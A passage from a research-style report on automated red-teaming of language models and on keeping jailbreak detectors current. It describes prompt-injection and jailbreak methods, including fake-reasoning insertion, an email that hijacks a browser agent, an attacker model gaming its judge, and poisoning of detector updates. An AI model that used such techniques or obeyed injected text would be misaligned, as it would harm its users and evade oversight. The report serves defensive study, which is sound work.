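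1. The program chooses a task, a defender model, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a harmful goal.
2. The attacker writes drafts and tries them on the defender, usually seeing how it responds.
3. The attacker submits a final version, and automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender meets the attack while carrying out its task.
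5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. Both models train on the result.

Letting the attacker revise its drafts is more efficient than making it start over each time. In one test, an untrained attacker succeeded more often by revising one attack over a series of queries than by making the same number of independent attempts.

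Self-play can also collapse onto a narrow class of attacks, as often happened when the attacker trained against only one defender. The OpenAI team addressed this by training against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack worked on all of them. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks developed for one often failed on the others. This failure to transfer is a more useful sign of variety than different wording, because it shows that the attacks exploit different weaknesses.

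The attacker could game the judge here as well. In some tasks, the attacker had to make a model break a developer's rule, and it learned to exploit unclearly worded rules. If a rule banned unusual symbols, for example, the attacker could ask for a reply in Chinese, and the judge would count the Chinese characters as a violation. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues rejected prompts that already contained the harmful content and only asked the model to translate it. They also rejected prompts that did not resemble a plausible user conversation, which should make the attacks they found more realistic.

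### Automated red-teaming at OpenAI and Google

In 2025, OpenAI was already using an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to search for ways to hijack its released browser agent, as described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The attacker could test draft attacks in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. It found a new class of attack, which prompted OpenAI to update the agent's model and the safeguards around it. In one example, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation instead of an out-of-office reply.

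Access to the agent's private reasoning helps a developer find attacks before outsiders do. It may also lead the search to attacks that outsiders would be unlikely to find, so some results may have little relevance to real use. OpenAI says it can feed techniques it sees in real attacks back into the search, which should keep the results closer to what attackers do. OpenAI gave no figures for how much the updated agent improved.

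The GPT-Red paper reports results for GPT-5.6, a later model that OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one set of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from the hijacking competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. On attacks, tasks and settings kept out of training, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

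GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides this training, so comparing them cannot show how much GPT-Red contributed. A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues is better evidence. They trained defenders against either an attacker that learned through self-play or attackers that did not learn. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

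Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, and few other developers could devote that much to it. GPT-Red is also strongest at hijacking. Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks over several turns, and attacks that use images.

Google DeepMind's automated attacks on Gemini were much cheaper, and a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to create. The team gave the best attacks as examples to a language model, which wrote thousands of variants for training. These variants add quantity and variety of style, but probably few new tactics. In the tests of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 described earlier, the average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 42% after that training, though, as with GPT-5.6, the newer model had other changes too.

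### Whether machines find what people find

GPT-Red did better than both people and GPT-5.5 at attacking GPT-5.1 in the competition's scenarios. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it could not test its drafts and did better when it could. The human competitors also saw how the models responded, so the results with testing are the fairer comparison. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a range of its past models, which may have given it an advantage over people attacking GPT-5.1 for the first time.

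Comparing human and automated attacks also requires the same definition of success for both. In the contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a human attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. An automated attack counted as long as the agent completed the attacker's task, so a higher success rate for automated attacks could simply reflect the easier standard.

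Neither comparison shows whether machines find the same kinds of attack as people. A program could succeed in more scenarios by using three tactics very well, while the human competitors used 27 with mixed results. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

There is some evidence that automated attackers find the same attacks as people. One of GPT-Red's most effective tactics was to insert text that looks like the target model's own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues describe this tactic as independently novel when GPT-Red discovered it. But human competitors also used fake reasoning in the late 2025 competition, where it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies. GPT-Red apparently found the tactic without being shown it, although its versions may have been more elaborate. However, OpenAI says that the attacker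 it built for the browser agent found strategies missing from both its human red-teaming and outside reports, but does not say how many, or whether people later used them.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in a replay of the competition's dataset. The one apparent success was a grading error. This suggests that defending against machine-found attacks can help against human ones. But it is weak evidence that the machine-found attacks covered the human tactics, because the human attacks were written for older models and GPT-5.6 had many other kinds of training.

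A better test would have people label GPT-Red's attacks with the competition's 27 strategies, adding new labels where none fits. The share of the 27 human strategies that appear in GPT-Red's attacks would measure how much of the human set it covers, and the number of new labels would measure how many strategies it adds. Weighting each human strategy by how often it appears in real traffic would show whether any missing strategies matter much in practice.

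### Mixing the sources

People seem best at finding new tactics, and automated search at generating attacks that use them, which suggests dividing the work. Logs show which tactics real users already use and how often. Experts and participants in bounties and competitions look for tactics missing from the collection. Whenever they find one, an automated search applies it to every harm and produces variants. People then read a sample of the results to remove the judge's mistakes and check whether the attacks resemble anything in the logs. A smaller part of the automated budget should go to open-ended search, which sometimes finds tactics that people have missed.

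A team can divide its budget by estimating what the next new tactic from each source will cost. The Good-Turing method works here too. The team pools the attacks from all its sources, labels their tactics, and counts how many attacks from each source use a tactic found nowhere else in the pool. Dividing the cost per attack by the share of such attacks gives the estimate. Here is an invented example:

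| Source | Attacks found | Cost per attack | Attacks with a unique tactic | Estimated cost of next new tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 10,000 | $1 | 2 | $5,000 |
| Competition | 1,000 | $40 | 20 | $2,000 |
| Expert team | 50 | $600 | 5 | $6,000 |

The next dollar is best spent on the competition, even though each of its attacks costs 40 times as much as an automated one. The estimate for automated search is very uncertain because it rests on only two attacks, and the true cost could easily be anywhere from about $1,400 to $41,000. The team should move money gradually and keep funding every source.

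The easiest new tactic to find is not always the most useful, so the team should make a separate estimate for the most serious harms, counting only tactics that get past the current defence. It should update these estimates whenever the defence changes, since tactics that used to fail may start to work.

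## Updating defences as attacks change

A new attack keeps working until the developer changes the defence. Suppose users start pasting a new role-play template into a chatbot, and its detector misses it. Getting from the first sighting to a tested update takes seven steps:

1. Detect the failure. A slower check on the model's responses finds harmful help that the detector let through.
2. Confirm the cause. A reviewer tries the template with other harmful requests, because the model may simply have failed to refuse that one.
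3. Generalise. A language model writes variants aimed at other harms, along with harmless prompts in the same style.
4. Retrain the detector on the variants, older attacks and benign prompts.
5. Check for regressions, which are old attacks that the new detector misses or harmless prompts that it newly flags.
6. Release the new detector, starting with a shadow deployment.
7. Keep some examples out of training for later tests.

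A team that has seen an attack only once can train on variants of that example and test on later examples from real users, because a single example cannot be split between training and testing.

### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

How often a team has to repeat these steps depends on how quickly attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and ran it unchanged on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

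The benign prompts came from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the collection Shen and colleagues gathered from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Piet and colleagues relabelled that material by hand and rejected about two thirds of it, mostly because the prompts would not work with any harmful request a user might add.

The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. The team used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreak templates, to get vote counts for 76 templates during the year. For each day, the team drew ten jailbreaks at random. On average, half the draws imitated novices by picking templates in proportion to their votes, and the rest imitated experienced users by picking templates in proportion to how fast their votes were rising. The team then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak.

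Votes only roughly indicate how often people use a template. The team also excluded each template until the day its votes peaked, so the dataset omits the period before an attack becomes popular, when a developer would most like to catch it.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Regular retraining would keep a detector up to date, but having people label every prompt would be too expensive. Piet and colleagues had people label only the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labelled every prompt that arrived, and the team trained a new detector on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct.

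With thresholds set for 0.1% false positives, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. Weekly retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better.

The loop depends on new attacks being similar enough to old ones for the detector to label them correctly. If the detector labels a jailbreak as benign, the next detector learns to let similar jailbreaks through. The table shows how detection rates changed when the team started with fewer human labels or retrained less often.

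| Human labels at the start | Retraining | False-positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

When the detector started with one week of human labels, retraining it monthly on its own labels barely helped. Retraining it weekly on its own labels did slightly worse than not retraining it at all (97.5% against 98.0% at a 1% false-positive rate), but the team ran most of these tests only once, so the half-point difference could be chance. Detection stayed high with correct labels on the same schedules, so wrong labels must have caused most of the shortfall.

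To save money, the team tried retraining the detector on only the half of the data where its predictions were least certain. When they started with a month of labels, this reduced detection at 1% false positives from 99.8% to 97.8%. The detector is also most likely to have mislabelled those prompts.

Self-training would probably be harder on a live service, where attacks are much rarer. About one in six prompts in this dataset is a jailbreak, so if the detector's threshold flags 0.1% of benign prompts, about 99.5% of its jailbreak labels will be correct. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about half of those labels would be correct. The next detector, trained on these labels, would then learn to flag more benign prompts like the mislabelled ones.

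The dataset also contains few new templates. It includes 74 of the 76 JailbreakChat templates, each appearing about 40 times on average, so at most 74 of the 3,000 draws can be a template's first appearance. A detector that missed half of these first appearances and caught everything else would lose only 1.2 percentage points. The results are good evidence that self-training can keep detecting familiar templates as users add new requests to them, but much weaker evidence about how well it detects a new attack on the first day.

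The benign prompts all come from WildChat and nearly all the jailbreaks come from elsewhere, so a prompt's source reveals its label, as it did in many of the datasets Fomin tested. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. An attacker who knew about it could keep trying prompts until one got through, and the loop would then add that prompt to the training data as benign.

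### Testing what a suspect prompt can unlock

Piet and colleagues built a second monitor for attacks that self-training would miss. It tests what a prompt can make a model do. The monitor first selects prompts whose responses OpenAI's moderation tool marks as harmful. GPT-4o-mini then separates the suspected jailbreak template from the harmful request. The monitor inserts ten known harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, into the template and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B. If the responses contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the template as a jailbreak.

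Counting kinds of harm rather than harmful responses avoids a common mistake. If a prompt inserts a request into a long violent story, a model may ignore the request and continue the story in all ten responses. Those responses would all be harmful in the same way, so the prompt would score only one.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 81.5% of all jailbreaks and 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful response. The self-trained detector did better on this dataset but much worse on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that the dataset didn't contain. The monitor caught 79% of the GCG attacks that produced harmful responses, while the detector caught 14%. For AutoDAN, the figures were 51% and 10%.

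Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to alert analysts to possible new attacks, since it may raise too many false alarms for automatic retraining. It also finds only reusable jailbreaks, so it would miss a pretext written for one particular request. OpenAI's tool probably would not have flagged the routine-looking technical answers that the espionage group got from Claude.

A developer should run the test on its own model where possible. A template that works on Mistral may fail against a better-defended model, and a test on Mistral may miss templates written for that model.

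### From one example to many

After confirming a new attack, a team may have only one or two examples to train on. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether that is enough. For each of six published attack methods, they gave five defences between one and 25 successful examples. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants per method, aimed at other harmful requests.

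Fine-tuning a detector on the variants worked best. With one example of each method, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new attacks made the same way, and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as one that used a different cipher. A defence that searched for patterns in the text also did well on new attacks made the same way, but lost more of its protection on the altered versions.

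When the team trained the detector on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated variants. Some variants were poor because the language model had changed the request or dropped the attack tactic, so teams should read a sample before training on them.

Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly, but the detector had trained on benign prompts from WildChat, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a completely new method appears, because the detector trained on all six methods at once and the altered versions were based on those six.

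Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes a test closer to real use. The company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming in half by date. After it trained a classifier on variants of the first half, the attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

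A split by date is more realistic than a random one, but this split probably still made the task easier than it would be in a real deployment. Red-teamers who found a promising approach in the first half had good reason to keep using it in the second. They were also attacking the old classifier, so nobody was trying to get around the update. A fairer test would be to give the same people the new classifier and measure how long they take to break it.

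### How fast is fast enough

Anthropic says training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though releasing it could add days. The company expects to fix many jailbreaks in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, and to need weeks or months for attacks that require a new kind of defence.

The company also expects highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks that work across a whole field of dangerous questions to be available on no more than one day in five to ten. Whether it can meet that expectation depends on how often such jailbreaks appear. If they appear at random, every *m* days on average, and each works for *d* days, then the share of days with at least one available is

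$$1 - e^{-d/m}$$

If each jailbreak works for five days, new ones can appear no more than about once every 22 days if the model is to be vulnerable on at most one day in five, or every 47 days for one day in ten. The five days start when the jailbreak becomes public, so they include the time taken to discover it as well as the time taken to retrain the model.

Even a quick fix comes too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage or the attacker needs help over a long period. Anthropic assumes that someone building a weapon that could do such harm would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but admits it is unsure. If an attacker could get a usable plan in a single session, the developer would have to rely much more on stopping the first attempt.

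### Updating the detector or the model

A detector is usually much quicker and cheaper to update than the model it protects. Piet and colleagues point out that large models take so long to retrain that their safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a 137-million-parameter detector in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Updating a detector also leaves the model's other abilities unchanged, so the developer has less to retest.

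Yang and colleagues' detector updates itself whenever it receives an unfamiliar prompt. In tests on ten kinds of attack, it needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on each, but some attacks required many more, up to 38. Translation into Zulu and one of the encoding attacks were among the hardest to learn.

Training a detector on new attacks can also make it worse at catching old ones. In one test, the team trained a single detector on all ten attacks in turn, and it caught every test example. But they tested the detector on each attack just after training on it, so the result doesn't show whether it still caught the first attack after training on the tenth. To measure this, a team has to rerun every earlier test after each update.

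Yang and colleagues checked whether the updates harmed performance on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. They used the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are truly unsafe. LoRA scored about 85%, compared with 80% for full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. They conclude that LoRA preserves more of what the detector had already learned.

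These scores could hide a serious false-positive problem. The test had 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones, so a detector that flagged all 954 would catch every unsafe prompt with 67% precision and score 80.3% on F1. Full fine-tuning scored between 80.0% and 80.1% after every attack and detected 100% of the attacks themselves. If the team calculated F1 for the unsafe class, as is usual, the fully fine-tuned detector may have been flagging nearly everything. The updates used only jailbreaks, which could explain this. Adding benign prompts to each update and reporting the false-positive rate separately would settle the question.

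Over-refusal is easier to control in a detector than in a model because the team can reset the detector's threshold after retraining, as Peng and colleagues did. A model has no single threshold to adjust, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed how much its over-refusal depends on the mix of training data. Detectors can still become too strict in particular fields. After Anthropic's rapid update, the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

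Retraining the model is still useful because someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the detector, and a detector may miss an attack that a well-trained model would refuse. A sensible approach is to update the detector first, then include the new attack and its harmless lookalikes in the model's next scheduled training.

### When users poison the updates

A defence that learns from users' attacks gives those users some control over what it learns. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers could exploit this by submitting specially prepared jailbreaks. Submissions affecting 1% of the training data could make an updated detector flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless prompt, or miss up to 96% of harmful requests that carried a signal chosen by the attacker.

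An average false-positive rate may not reveal this kind of damage. When the team targeted individual academic subjects, the detector wrongly flagged an average of 77.8% of questions in the targeted subject but only 4.7% in the others. A developer therefore needs to check false positives by subject and format before every release.

Screening submissions makes poisoning harder but doesn't prevent it. A language model that checked them missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. In this experiment, 18 poisoned submissions were enough to reach 1% of the training data. At that miss rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 to get 18 through, which is still possible for someone with many accounts.

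Replacing the model that wrote the variants with one hardened against manipulation worked better, cutting false positives on the targeted subject from 98% to zero in the one case tested. Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapted to this model might still succeed. They also argue that a rapid-response system cannot adapt quickly, generalise well and resist poisoned data all at once. Their results show that these goals conflict in current systems, but the hardened model's success is a reason to doubt that the conflict is unavoidable.

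Generating many variants from a few examples makes poisoning more dangerous. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, each submission produced about three training examples. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, a single observed attack could produce 1,000 examples, or about a twelfth of the training data. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting how much training data comes from any one submission or account, and by having people read some variants from each new source before training.

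### Privacy and sharing between companies

Privacy rules limit what a team can learn from its users' attacks. Piet and colleagues say the most accurate test would use model providers' own traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented this, so they simulated the traffic from votes. Providers have the traffic, but their customer contracts may forbid training on it, and users may have the right to delete their conversations.

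One solution is to keep the attack template and discard the rest of the conversation. In Piet and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini separated the template from the request correctly 95% of the time. Some of its errors left part of the request in the template, so a person should check the text before the team stores it. Their monitor also sends users' prompts to models run by another company, which a provider could avoid by running equivalent models itself.

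Generated variants can replace the original conversation in training data, as long as they don't copy personal details from it. They are less suitable for testing, because they may be easier or harder to detect than what the user wrote. If a provider has to delete the originals after a fixed period, it should first compare detection rates on the originals and their replacements.

Sharing attacks with other companies can give them time to prepare, because an attack that breaks a strong model often works on others too, as the hijacking competition showed. A useful report would contain the attack template without the user's request, the date of the first sighting, the tactics and the models affected. The receiving company should test the attack on its own system to check that it works there and to avoid importing poisoned data.

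Sharing attacks also has drawbacks. Every recipient could leak them, so a company may want to fix its own system first, but the other companies remain exposed while it waits. If all the companies train on the same pool of attacks, none of them can use that pool as an independent test, though they could agree to keep part of it out of training. Researchers can also share their findings before publishing them, as Huang and colleagues did with the developers they thought their attack might affect.

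### A working schedule

A team needs to update its defences on a regular schedule and also immediately after certain events. The intervals below are a reasonable starting point for a large public service, and a small service could use longer ones.

| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Every day | Reviews prompts flagged by the slower monitor and a random sample of other traffic |
| Every week | Tests the current detector on newly labelled prompts, then retrains it |
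| When someone confirms a new tactic | Goes through the seven steps, starting the same day if the harm is severe |
| When the mix of attacks changes suddenly | Stops self-labelling and has people label a new sample |
| Before launching a new model, tool or form of access | Runs every regression test and a new adaptive test |
| Every three months | Adds recent attacks and benign prompts to the refreshed test set |
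| Every year | Reviews which harms and attackers the defence is meant to stop |

Some of these triggers match existing practice. Anthropic reviews its safeguards before it releases a significantly different model, adds an existing model to a new product or offers a new form of access such as fine-tuning. It also reassesses them at least once a year, and allows 30 days to investigate and correct a change that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event, because a defence that worked with the old model may fail with the new one.

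Software can help detect a sudden change in the mix of attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes an alarm that compares the internal representations of incoming attacks with those of attacks from known sources. The ordinary detector still blocks individual prompts, and the alarm signals when the overall pattern has changed enough to justify recalibrating the detector or adding a new source.

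The team should keep old attacks in the training data, since people repost templates for months. Piet and colleagues retrained on everything they had collected, but they warn that this becomes expensive as the data grow. A fixed quota for each attack family would limit the cost without dropping any family. They got poor results when they retrained only on uncertain prompts, which suggests that the quota should include easy examples as well as hard ones.

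The team needs a fixed test set to show whether an update has broken something that used to work, and a refreshed one to show how well the defence handles recent attacks. A team with only a refreshed set would have the same problem as Maple and colleagues, who compared versions of the MLCommons benchmark when both the test and the models had changed. Neither set should contain training prompts or variants of them.

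Comparing the old and new detectors prompt by prompt gives a more precise result than comparing their averages. Suppose the frozen set has 1,000 attacks. The new detector misses 25 that the old one caught, and catches 15 that the old one missed. If *b* is the number newly missed and *c* the number newly caught, the net change and its approximate 95% margin are

$$(b - c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{b + c}$$

The new detector misses 10 ± 12 more attacks than the old one, so the overall decline could be chance. But if ten of the newly missed attacks came from a family with only 20 prompts in the set, and the new detector caught none from that family that the old one had missed, the team should treat the decline in that family as a real regression and fix it before release.

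The most useful measure of preparedness is the detection rate on each week's attacks before the detector trains on them. The team should measure it on a sample that people have labelled, because the detector's own labels would hide its misses. It should also track the time from an attack's first appearance to the release of a fix, and the false-positive rate on current traffic, since Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds can fail when benign prompts change. If reviewers start overturning more of the detector's labels, the team should suspend self-training until it knows why.
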